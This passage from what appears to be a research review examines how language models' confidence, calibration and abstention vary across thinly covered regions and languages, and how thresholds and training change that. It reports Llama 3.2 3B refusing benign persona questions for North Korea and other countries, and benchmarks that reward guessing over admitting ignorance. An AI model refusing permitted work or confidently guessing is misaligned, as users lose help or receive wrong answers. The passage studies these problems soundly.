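Testing whether models are less confident about places they know less well requires measuring their confidence separately for each place. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for five places where people write Chinese. Its 2,607 multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands local expressions. In a Malaysian or Singaporean coffee shop, for instance, a phrase that literally means "kicking a ball" can be an order for Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A question can have more than one right option, and a model has to pick all the right options and no others.

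The 11 models averaged 60.9% on expressions from Taiwan, 58.1% on those from mainland China, and only 31.5% on those from Singapore. The Singapore questions are answerable, since people scored 79.5% on them. The team then measured three of the models' token-probability confidence in every possible combination of options. The table gives the calibration error for GLM-4-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, next to its accuracy when it answered the questions normally.

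| Source of the expressions | Accuracy, answering normally | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39.8% | 0.66 |
| Mainland China | 66.0% | 0.52 |
| Malaysia | 68.3% | 0.41 |
| Taiwan | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Hong Kong | 39.8% | 0.21 |

Singapore has the largest error, as it did for the other two models, Qwen3-30B and SeaLLMs-v3-7B. Mainland China has the second-largest error even though it surely has the most text of the five regions, so the errors don't simply rise as familiarity falls.

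The scoring method accounts for some of this. An overconfident model with a calibration error of 0.52 can be right at most 48% of the time, but GLM-4 got 66% of the mainland questions right when it answered normally. Forcing the model to rank fixed combinations evidently made it less accurate. The effect was extreme for Qwen3-30B on the Singapore questions, where accuracy fell from 36.5% to 6.4%. With average confidence of 79%, its calibration error was 0.73, but it would have been about 0.42 at its normal accuracy. That is still serious overconfidence, but the published figure overstates what a user would encounter.

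GLM-4 was equally accurate on the Singapore and Hong Kong questions when it answered normally, but its calibration error was three times as large for Singapore. One likely reason is that the Hong Kong questions look unusual. They are mostly in written Cantonese, which has its own vocabulary and grammar, and Zheng and colleagues found that the model's internal vectors for them lay far from those for the other regions. Singapore expressions often consist of ordinary Mandarin words with a local meaning. A model's confidence may drop when the text itself is unfamiliar, but not when familiar words have a meaning it never learned. An external checker has the same weakness when it fails to distinguish a question about Tenom from one about Paris.

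GLM-4 apparently identified the local words in the Singapore questions but sometimes misinterpreted them. In its later layers, the words that mark an expression as local received more attention in these questions than in those from the mainland, Taiwan or Malaysia. When it answered a Singapore question wrongly, it also explained the local expression wrongly 60% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also tried lowering confidence by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Doubling it reduced GLM-4's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.07 for Hong Kong, but only from 0.66 to 0.42 for Singapore. So a single correction for "Chinese" would still leave Singaporean users with confidence scores far too high.

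### Conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence falls in a harder setting, though not by enough. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested small open-weight models on short descriptions of violent and political events in Nigeria and Cameroon. The models had to sort each event into one of six categories, such as battles, protests or violence against civilians, and state a confidence between 0 and 1. The correct labels came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict that researchers compile by hand.

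Muki and Owolabi call these confidences "softmax probabilities", which would make them token-probability confidence. But their prompts ask the model to write the numbers in its reply, so they are stated confidence. For two of the models, the published results are close to the numbers the models wrote:

| Model and country | Accuracy on all events | Share of events at 0.9 or above | Accuracy on those events |
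|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Nigeria | 86.5% | 84% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Cameroon | 66.5% | 64% | 69.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Nigeria | 81.0% | 51% | 89.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, Cameroon | 57.5% | 45% | 77.7% |

Both models gave high confidence less often for Cameroon, so their confidence responded to something about the country or its events. But answers given with a confidence of 0.9 were still less reliable for Cameroon. At that confidence, Llama was right 89% of the time about Nigeria and 69% of the time about Cameroon.

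Keeping only Llama's most confident answers raised its accuracy by about two points in each country, so its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones within a country. The same filter raised OLMo's accuracy on Cameroon by 20 points. Llama's results resemble the earlier hypothetical case of France and Sabah, where confidence varied only between places.

This study is only indirect evidence about geographic coverage. The models were given each event's description, so they didn't need to recall facts about Cameroon. Cameroon may also have had more events that are hard to classify. Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on African conflict data scored at least 94% in both countries, which shows that the descriptions usually contain enough information to classify the events. Those scores don't show whether the general models failed because they lacked knowledge about Cameroon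 or training on ACLED's categories. All four general models were also small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Admissions of ignorance in 213 countries

Llama-3 8B, a small open-weight model, guessed less readily than GPT-5.5 did. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* tested it with eight questions about each of 213 countries and territories, covering figures such as private investment in AI, the number of AI patents and the size of the AI workforce. The model replied that it had no data 44.0% of the time, gave a number or fact 11.4% of the time, and gave a vague answer 43.8% of the time. In the few remaining replies it objected to the question, for example by pointing out that Afghanistan is a country and not a computer.

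Nobody checked the model's numbers against real data. The questions asked for 2025 values, which Llama-3 8B can't have learned because Meta released it in 2024. At best, its numbers were projections from earlier years. "I don't know" was therefore the right reply for every country, including the United States, so the audit can't show whether the model distinguishes countries that its training data covers from those it doesn't.

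Its ranking of countries is weak evidence too. Of the 30 countries and territories with the most admissions of ignorance, ten are in sub-Saharan Africa, more than in any other region. The region contains a little under a quarter of the world's countries, so a random list of 30 would include about seven from there. The list also includes Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia.

Each country had only eight questions, so a single reply moves its rate by 12.5 points. If the model had admitted ignorance with the same 44% probability everywhere, about 17 of the 213 countries would still have had six or more admissions out of eight by chance. Any top 30 based on so few questions will include many countries by accident.

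Angola is among both the 30 countries for which the model most often admitted it didn't know and the 20 for which it most often gave a number. This is possible because the model rarely gave vague replies about Angola. Across countries, the model gave a number more than a quarter of the time when asked about private investment, but only about one time in twenty when asked about patents. Investment figures may have been easier to make up because they are common in news reports.

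### Refusals that have nothing to do with knowledge

Even a reliable difference in refusals between countries would not prove that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) tested four models on a task that requires little knowledge of any country. They told each model to answer as a person from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion that person would feel in an everyday situation. The situations came from an international survey and were the same for every country.

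GPT-4o mini never refused, and Gemma 2 and Mistral almost never did. Llama 3.2 3B refused far more often, and its rate depended heavily on the country:

| Assigned nationality | Refusals by Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 27.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 14.8% |
| Iraq | 9.4% |
| Afghanistan | 9.4% |
| Ukraine | 6.3% |
| Switzerland | 5.3% |
| Germany | 5.2% |
| Average for 22 African countries | 3.6% |
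| Average for 22 Western European and similar countries | 3.8% |

When asked to respond as a North Korean, the model refused to say how it would feel about getting into a crowded bus, or about a father coming home after a long illness. It answered the same questions for other nationalities, so it can't have lacked the knowledge. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model too cautious about certain countries. Their explanation fits the list, since most of the countries at the top are associated with war or authoritarian rule.

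If the refusals reflected thin coverage, the African countries should have had more of them than the Western European ones, but they had slightly fewer. That small difference means little. The team found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I don't" and "sorry", which can also appear in a genuine answer about feelings. False matches could also explain why Germany and Switzerland are in the top ten, but they could not plausibly produce a rate of 27% for North Korea alone.

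A researcher who asked this model factual questions about North Korea might therefore see many refusals and conclude that it can detect the limits of its knowledge. Asking it to imagine a bus ride as a North Korean would show that this conclusion is wrong.

Political caution is a less convincing explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's abstentions on the Chinese questions. It should have lowered the model's scores most on history and collective memory, but history was its best subject, at 51.0, and the only one of the five where it beat Opus 4.6. These scores combine all 11 languages, so they don't rule out caution about Chinese history in particular, but they make it more likely that the model was reacting to the language of the questions than to their subject.

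## How a confidence threshold treats well and thinly covered regions

An overconfident model can still be useful if its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In selective prediction, a developer sets a confidence threshold and the model answers only when its confidence reaches it. But a threshold that works well for questions about France may work badly for questions about Chad, and an average over all questions can hide the difference.

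### Answer rate and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard definitions. Let $c(X)$ be the model's confidence in its answer to a question $X$, and let $t$ be the threshold. The answer rate $\phi$ and the selective risk $R$ are then:

$$\phi(t) = P\bigl(c(X) \ge t\bigr), \qquad R(t) = P\bigl(\text{wrong} \mid c(X) \ge t\bigr)$$

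For a single region $r$, one computes both from the questions about that region only:

$$\phi_r(t) = P\bigl(c(X) \ge t \mid r\bigr), \qquad R_r(t) = P\bigl(\text{wrong} \mid c(X) \ge t,\, r\bigr)$$

If $\pi_r$ is the share of all questions that concern region $r$, the overall selective risk is

$$R(t) = \frac{\sum_r \pi_r\,\phi_r(t)\,R_r(t)}{\sum_r \pi_r\,\phi_r(t)}$$

A region therefore has little effect on the overall figure if few people ask about it or the model seldom answers their questions.

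Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually the selective risk. Plotting risk against answer rate for every threshold gives a curve called the risk-coverage curve. When the model answers every question, the risk is its ordinary error rate. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat. If confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the risk reaches zero once the answer rate has fallen to the model's accuracy.

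A developer has to pick a point on this curve, either by fixing a minimum answer rate and making the risk as low as possible, or by fixing a maximum risk and answering as many questions as possible (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*). Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm for the second approach uses labelled examples to find a loose threshold that still keeps the error below a target with high probability. For a classifier of everyday photographs, it guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the model's top five guesses would omit the right label at most 2% of the time, at an answer rate of almost 60%. The guarantee applies to the average over all images, so the error could be much higher for some kinds of image.

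### Two regions under one threshold

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each of two regions, and its confidence is either high or low.

| Region | High-confidence answers | Low-confidence answers | Error if it answers everything | Error if it answers only at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 right | 6 of 20 right | 18% | 5% |
| B | 27 of 60 right | 14 of 40 right | 59% | 55% |

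Answering only at high confidence cuts the error by 13 points in A but only 4 points in B, so the gap between the regions grows from 41 to 50 points. Over all 200 questions, the error falls from 38.5% to 26.4%, which obscures how little B improves. If only 5% of the questions concerned region B, the overall selective risk would be about 7%, although B's would still be 55%.

The threshold works better in A because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better there, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.55 in B. The threshold withholds 14 of A's 18 wrong answers but only 26 of B's 59. It also withholds 6 right answers in A and 14 in B.

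In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in classifiers of photographs, X-rays and text. They grouped the examples by whether a misleading cue was present. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the groups with the lowest accuracy less. On pairs of sentences, a threshold that halved the overall answer rate raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the model was more confident when it was wrong.

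Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence if an answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $t$ removes every answer with a margin between $-t$ and $t$. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, raising the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so accuracy rises; if the curve is centred below zero, accuracy falls. They proved that, for symmetric curves of this kind, raising the threshold increases accuracy in groups that start above 50% and reduces it in groups that start below.

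Accuracy on thinly covered places is often below 50%, as it was for Claude Opus 5 on Chad. The proof doesn't show that a threshold would lower accuracy there, though, because it assumes symmetric margins and real margins need not be symmetric. In region B, for example, accuracy rises from 41% to 45%.

A confidence threshold can lower a region's error rate and still leave it higher than chance would. To test for this, Jones and colleagues count the right and wrong answers that pass the threshold, then draw the same numbers at random from all the right and all the wrong answers. In the example, 103 right answers and 37 wrong ones pass. Drawing those numbers at random would give an expected error of about 11% in A and 45% in B. The threshold gives 5% in A and 55% in B, so it lowers A's error and raises B's relative to the random draw.

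A confidence threshold does not always widen the error gap between regions. Muki and Owolabi collected stated confidences for conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon, which allow the same calculation for two real countries. With a threshold of 0.9, Llama 3.2 3B's error gap between the countries stayed at 20 points, while OLMo 2 7B's shrank from 23.5 points to 11.5. This is only indirect evidence about coverage, since both models received a description of each event.

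### A threshold in 16 African languages

Grimbly measured how much a model would have to abstain in 16 African languages to be as reliable as it is in English. The main test has 500 four-option questions per language, professionally translated from an English exam benchmark. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters averaged 69% accuracy in English and 35% in the African languages. Token-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where it was above chance but much less useful.

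Grimbly then measured the largest share of African-language questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate on all the English questions. The average share was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. It was highest for Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% for most languages. On average, a model would therefore have to abstain on more than nine in ten African-language questions to be as reliable as it is when it answers every English question.

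Low accuracy accounts for about half of this shortfall. With a perfect ranking, a model would give all its right answers first and then add wrong ones until its error rate reached the English level. Right answers would then make up the same share of its answers as they do in English, so the largest possible answer rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy in the African language}}{\text{accuracy in English}}$$

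This ratio averages 50.8% across the models. Poor ranking accounts for the rest of the drop, from 50.8% to 7.6%.

Other confidence signals were no better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 in the African languages. With agreement confidence, none of the three models tested could answer any questions at the English error rate. Larger models did not solve the problem either. Between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

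Even 7.6% may be optimistic, because Grimbly chose each threshold using the same answers used to calculate the share. A developer would have to choose the threshold in advance, and the error on new questions could then exceed the limit.

### Why recalibration cannot raise the share

The models were badly overconfident in the African languages, with a calibration error of 0.43. Grimbly reduced this to about 0.05 with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, here a separate one for each model and language, to convert confidence into a more realistic probability. But in the half of the data used for this test, the models could still answer 7.5% of questions at the English error rate, the same share as before scaling.

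The calibration curve always rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order. At any answer rate, the model answers the same questions and makes the same mistakes, so its risk-coverage curve doesn't change. A developer may learn that a confidence of 0.9 means a 40% chance of being right, and can move the threshold accordingly. Raising the share would take either more correct answers or a signal that orders the existing answers better.

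### Harder questions or weaker confidence

The gap between 0.60 and 0.82 does not prove that confidence works worse in African languages, because it could also come from differences in how hard the questions are for the models. Part of a high AUROC comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which is impossible if nearly all the questions are hard. Grimbly rated the difficulty of each English question by how often about 5,200 other models got it wrong. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all questions in African languages.

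The size of the gap therefore depends on which English questions one uses for comparison:

| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | +0.015 |
| All questions, compared within levels of equal English difficulty | −0.191 |

Matching accuracy almost removes the gap, but it compares African-language questions with English questions on which confidence hardly works. Comparing questions of equal English difficulty leaves 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the method. However, a question that is moderately hard in English may be very hard for the same model in Wolof, and the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. Grimbly concludes that the data cannot separate the effect of weaker confidence from that of harder questions.

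The cause makes no difference to someone who needs reliable answers in Wolof today, but it affects what a developer should fix. If difficulty is the cause, improving the model's command of Wolof should also improve the ranking. If the confidence signal is weak, the developer would need a better one.

### Evidence about language, not place

All of Grimbly's questions are translations from English, so the Swahili version tests the same fact as the English one. Many, such as those on elementary mathematics, have nothing to do with East Africa. A model could fail the Swahili version simply because it reads Swahili poorly. When Grimbly machine-translated the questions back into English, the eight smaller models became 9 points more accurate and their AUROC rose by 0.06.

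The 7.6% figure therefore can't be applied to questions about thinly covered places. Measuring the effect of place would require keeping the language fixed and varying the place. There is some reason to expect a similar problem, though, because AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve across all combinations of model and language, including English. If the same relationship holds across places, confidence will do a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones for places where accuracy is low. But missing facts may affect confidence differently than poor comprehension of a language does.

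### When the threshold withholds right answers

A shared threshold has also produced the opposite problem in commercial systems, where some groups get fewer answers but the answers they do get are hardly any worse. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option in a fixed set. The team sent them 1,000 requests like those people make to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and asked which of 59 things the user wanted.

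With a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's service handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Its error rate on handled requests was at most 8.1% in any language. Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference. Among requests that a service classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

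These requests were also translations from English, so the English wording may have been more natural. To check, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The English versions still passed 25 to 33 points more often. Like Grimbly's results, this is evidence about language.

The effect of a shared threshold thus depends on how far a model's confidence falls on questions about thinly covered regions. Users get wrong answers if it stays high and too few right ones if it falls too far. Chen and colleagues found high stated confidence on questions about local culture, which suggests that chatbots are more likely to give wrong answers than to withhold right ones.

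### A threshold for each region

One obvious remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each region. For the two example regions, the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 answers, 18% wrong | 100 answers, 59% wrong |
| Answer only at high confidence | 80 answers, 5% wrong | 60 answers, 55% wrong |
| At most 5% wrong in each region | 80 answers, 5% wrong | no answers |
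| 80 answers in each region | 80 answers, 5% wrong | 80 answers, about 58% wrong |

No threshold can bring B's error down to 5%, because even its high-confidence answers are wrong more than half the time. Giving B as many answers as A would mean adding 20 low-confidence answers, about 7 of them right and 13 wrong.

Yao and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each language, all aiming for an error of 5%. The answer rate for English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average for the other languages. On new requests, about half of the thresholds missed the target, as expected, since a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will often miss it on the next.

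A stricter procedure can certify with 90% confidence that the true error is at most 5%, but it needs many labelled examples. A developer needs at least 45 answered questions with no mistakes, because if the true error were above 5%, the chance of 45 right answers in a row would be less than $0.95^{45} \approx 0.10$. If there are any mistakes, the developer needs more. If one question in ten passes the threshold, getting 45 answered questions takes about 450 labelled questions.

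With 300 labelled requests per language, the procedure certified a threshold in 63% of trials on Microsoft's service, 55% on Perplexity's and 11% on OpenAI's. Collecting 300 questions for each of the 54 African countries would mean checking 16,200 answers, and the answers are hardest to check for countries with few written sources.

A country may also be too large a unit for setting a threshold. Claude Opus 5 was far more accurate on African politics than on official statistics, so a single threshold for Chad could be too strict for politics and too loose for statistics. The system also has to work out which region a question concerns, and some questions, such as "What is the speed limit on the motorway?", don't specify one.

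### Equal guarantees for each region

Instead of a single answer, a system can give a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This is conformal prediction. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed giving every group the same guarantee. For multiple-choice questions about region $r$, a simple version works as follows:

1. Collect $n_r$ questions about the region with known answers. Score each one as 1 minus the model's token-probability confidence in the right option.
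2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (n_r+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff $q_r$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of misses.
3. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep those that score at most $q_r$.

If the new questions resemble the labelled ones, then

$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the right answer} \mid r\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

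The system can answer when the set contains one option, and abstain or show the whole set when it contains several. The guarantee needs fewer labels than a certified threshold does. For $\alpha = 0.05$, 19 questions per region are enough to define the cutoff, although the cutoff will vary a lot with so few. The method also needs a list of possible answers to score, which a free-text chatbot does not automatically have.

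The guarantee does not limit the error rate among the answers the system gives. Suppose 20 of 100 sets contain a single option and 10 of those options are wrong, while the other 80 sets all include the right answer. The sets meet a 90% guarantee, but half of the single-option answers are wrong.

Giving every language the same guarantee can also widen the differences in service between them. When Yao and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language on OpenAI's service, the answer sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time in every language. But the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of sets with only one option grew from 30 to 51 points, partly because the service rounds its probabilities.

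Long sets are also less helpful to people. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers prediction sets to help with three classification tasks. Giving each group the same guarantee made the volunteers' gains in accuracy more unequal across groups than using a single cutoff did. The team recommends equalising set sizes, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also favours methods that do this.

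Romano and colleagues expected less precise predictions for some groups and regard this imprecision as useful information. A wide range shows decision-makers that the model works poorly for a group and may prompt them to collect more data. That is a good reason to show developers long sets for Chad, but a long set does little for a user there who needs an answer.

### Calibration within each region

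A third remedy is to calibrate confidence separately for each region, so that 80% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in every region. In the example, A's high-confidence answers would get 0.95 and its low-confidence ones 0.30. B's would get 0.45 and 0.35. A shared threshold of 0.9 would then let through 80 answers about A and none about B.

This is consistent with Grimbly's result, because recalibration leaves the order of answers within each region unchanged and so can't improve region B's risk-coverage curve. But it changes how B's answers rank against A's, so a shared threshold corresponds to a different point on B's curve. Users in region B would get no answers instead of mostly wrong ones.

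Regional calibration also rules out equal answer rates at every threshold, unless the model is equally accurate in every region. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that groups have equal answer rates at every threshold only if confidence has the same distribution in each group. When confidence is calibrated within a region, its average there equals the model's accuracy, so regions with different accuracy must have different confidence distributions.

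A developer could use another score that spreads abstentions more evenly, but this can increase errors. When Sahoo and colleagues tried one on image classifiers, it narrowed the gaps in answer rate on a set of bird photographs but raised the overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second set of images, it raised the error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not reliably narrow the gaps.

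### Whether unequal abstention is fair

One objection to a single threshold is that it serves users in different regions unequally. At the same confidence, answers are wrong 55% of the time for a user in region B and 5% of the time for a user in region A, and the user in region B cannot tell the difference. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that a formally neutral threshold can amount to unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. They studied predictions about loans and reoffending, where a model that abstains passes the case to a human who decides without its help. Region is not a protected characteristic under the Act, but it often correlates with nationality or ethnic origin, which are protected. It is unclear how far the argument extends to chatbots.

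Strict regional thresholds can also harm users. A 5% limit would withhold all 41 right answers about region B, including any that a user could easily have checked. People who already have few written sources would get no help from the model either, while the developer could report an excellent error rate. Sargeant and colleagues similarly object that abstention in lending would mean longer waits and less consistent decisions for applicants from poorly documented groups, even if they were as creditworthy as everyone else.

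Much of this dispute is about the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $k$ and abstaining is worth nothing. Answering is then worthwhile if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

B's high-confidence answers are right 45% of the time, so they are worth giving only if $k$ is below about 0.82. That might hold for a question about a local dish, where a mistake does little harm, but probably not for one about the dose of a medicine. On this view, the fair rule is one threshold per type of question, applied to confidence calibrated in every region. B would still get fewer answers, but the rule would withhold only those expected to do more harm than good.

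The benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one may also differ between regions. Someone with no clinic or library nearby benefits more from a right answer, but a wrong one is also more dangerous because that person has less chance of finding the mistake. Poor access to other sources therefore does not by itself justify a looser threshold.

A developer can avoid some of the conflict by showing uncertain answers with a clear warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider this legally safer than withholding the answers, because users keep access to the information. They are less sure that it leads to better decisions, since people often rely too much on model output and struggle to interpret uncertainty. For region B, an honest warning would say that the answer is more likely wrong than right.

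Thresholds and warnings don't change the answers. Jones and colleagues got better results by training their classifiers to reduce error in the worst-performing group. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and raising the threshold then helped every group. The method requires group labels during training. For the commercial services, translating requests into English cut the average gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but English still led by 7 to 14 points when every language had to meet the 5% error target. Translation helps when a model performs better in English than in the user's language, but it can't supply a fact about Sabah that the model never learned.

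## Training models to abstain or hedge on thinly covered places

Training can change a model's behaviour so that it declines a question about Murut funerals when it doesn't know the answer, whereas a threshold only filters the answers the model gives. Much of current training and testing discourages models from declining, because it rewards guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that guessing is then always the better policy. A model with a 10% chance of naming the right mourning period scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit at most. Developers compete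 on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. The main score of *MSQA* has a milder form of the same flaw.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

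$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then scores zero on average, and one with a 45% chance scores −1.2. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues want each test question to state the confidence threshold for answering. A model could then guess when the penalty for a wrong answer is low and abstain when it is high, and testers could check whether its behavior changes with the threshold.

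Besides grading, the same paper identifies a cause of wrong answers in the training data. It proves that for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in that data. The year a small district opened its town hall is such a fact. Thinly covered places probably have many facts that the training data mentions only once, so later training has more errors to correct there.

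### Fine-tuning on a model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a model's own mistakes to teach it when to be unsure:

1. The model answers every training question once. The questions it gets right form a "certain" set and the rest an "uncertain" set.
2. Each training example consists of the question, the reference answer, and a statement: "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
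3. The model learns to reproduce the answers and the statements. At test time it answers first and then completes the sentence "I am…".

The team ranked the answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On exam subjects absent from training, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with the method and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. Across three small models and two datasets, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six tests on unseen subjects.

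The labels are unreliable when the model guesses. On four-option questions, a model that guesses gets about a quarter right, and the method then trains it to express certainty in those answers. A variant avoids rewarding lucky guesses by asking each question ten times and labeling the half with the least consistent answers as uncertain. But if a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, as may happen on some Ghanaian and Nigerian exam questions, the variant would train it to express certainty in that answer.

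Later studies use different versions of the method. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) keeps the reference answers in the training data, as the original does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the answer with "I don't know" if none of the model's 256 attempts was right.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers

In fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate finished replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

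Suppose a model gets a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If it answers a question about Tenom wrongly six times and abstains twice, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If it answers a question about Paris correctly six times and abstains twice, the average is +0.75 and the abstentions become less likely. A reward that treats abstentions as mistakes would give all eight Tenom replies the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them.

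The table gives closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The guess rates and selective risks follow from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 74% | 53% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| R-Tuning, as Wei and colleagues ran it | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 53% | 60% |
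| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 27% | 30% |

The fourth row supports the incentive argument, since the model stopped abstaining when training rewarded abstentions no more than mistakes. TruthRL removed about twenty wrong answers for every right answer it lost. On Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was about seven to one, still far better than the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, which removed about three wrong answers for every two right answers lost. However, the two comparisons use different questions, and TruthRL's training questions came from the same benchmark as its test questions.

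Wei and colleagues call the zero reward for abstaining the best choice, but this depends on how much a mistake costs. With a reward of $r$ for abstaining, answering pays only if $p - (1-p) > r$, so the threshold is $(1+r)/2$. They tried three values of $r$ on the same model, this time with search results in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus three times wrong |
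|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, the positive reward scores higher. A developer should probably train with the stricter setting for questions about medicine doses in a thinly covered region.

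### Keeping up with what the model knows

A model's knowledge changes during training, so labels of what it knew beforehand go out of date. Wei and colleagues found that adding a reward for abstaining on questions the original model could not answer made results worse, and they suspect outdated labels are the reason. Several methods from 2026 address this by estimating what the model knows as training proceeds.

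*KARL* (2026) uses the replies sampled during training to estimate which questions the model can answer. It trains in two stages, so that the model explores what it can answer before it learns when to abstain. *REIN* (2026) treats a question as within the model's knowledge if at least one sampled answer is right, and penalises abstention on such questions. This rule works badly for multiple choice. A model that guesses at random eight times among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once, and would then be penalised for abstaining even though it didn't know the answer.

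*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for its fixed threshold of 50% and makes the reward for abstaining depend on difficulty. If a share $p$ of the attempts at a question succeed, abstaining earns $1 - 2p$ and attempting earns $2p - 1$ on average. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$, so the threshold is still 50%. The new reward does strengthen the incentive to attempt very easy questions and to abstain on very hard ones.

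*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses the model's internal signals to build its fine-tuning data, because ordinary abstention training can leave a model either too cautious or too ready to guess. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and then name the missing information or ask for it. That would be the right response to a question about a motorway speed limit that doesn't name the country.

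### Rewarding accurate confidence

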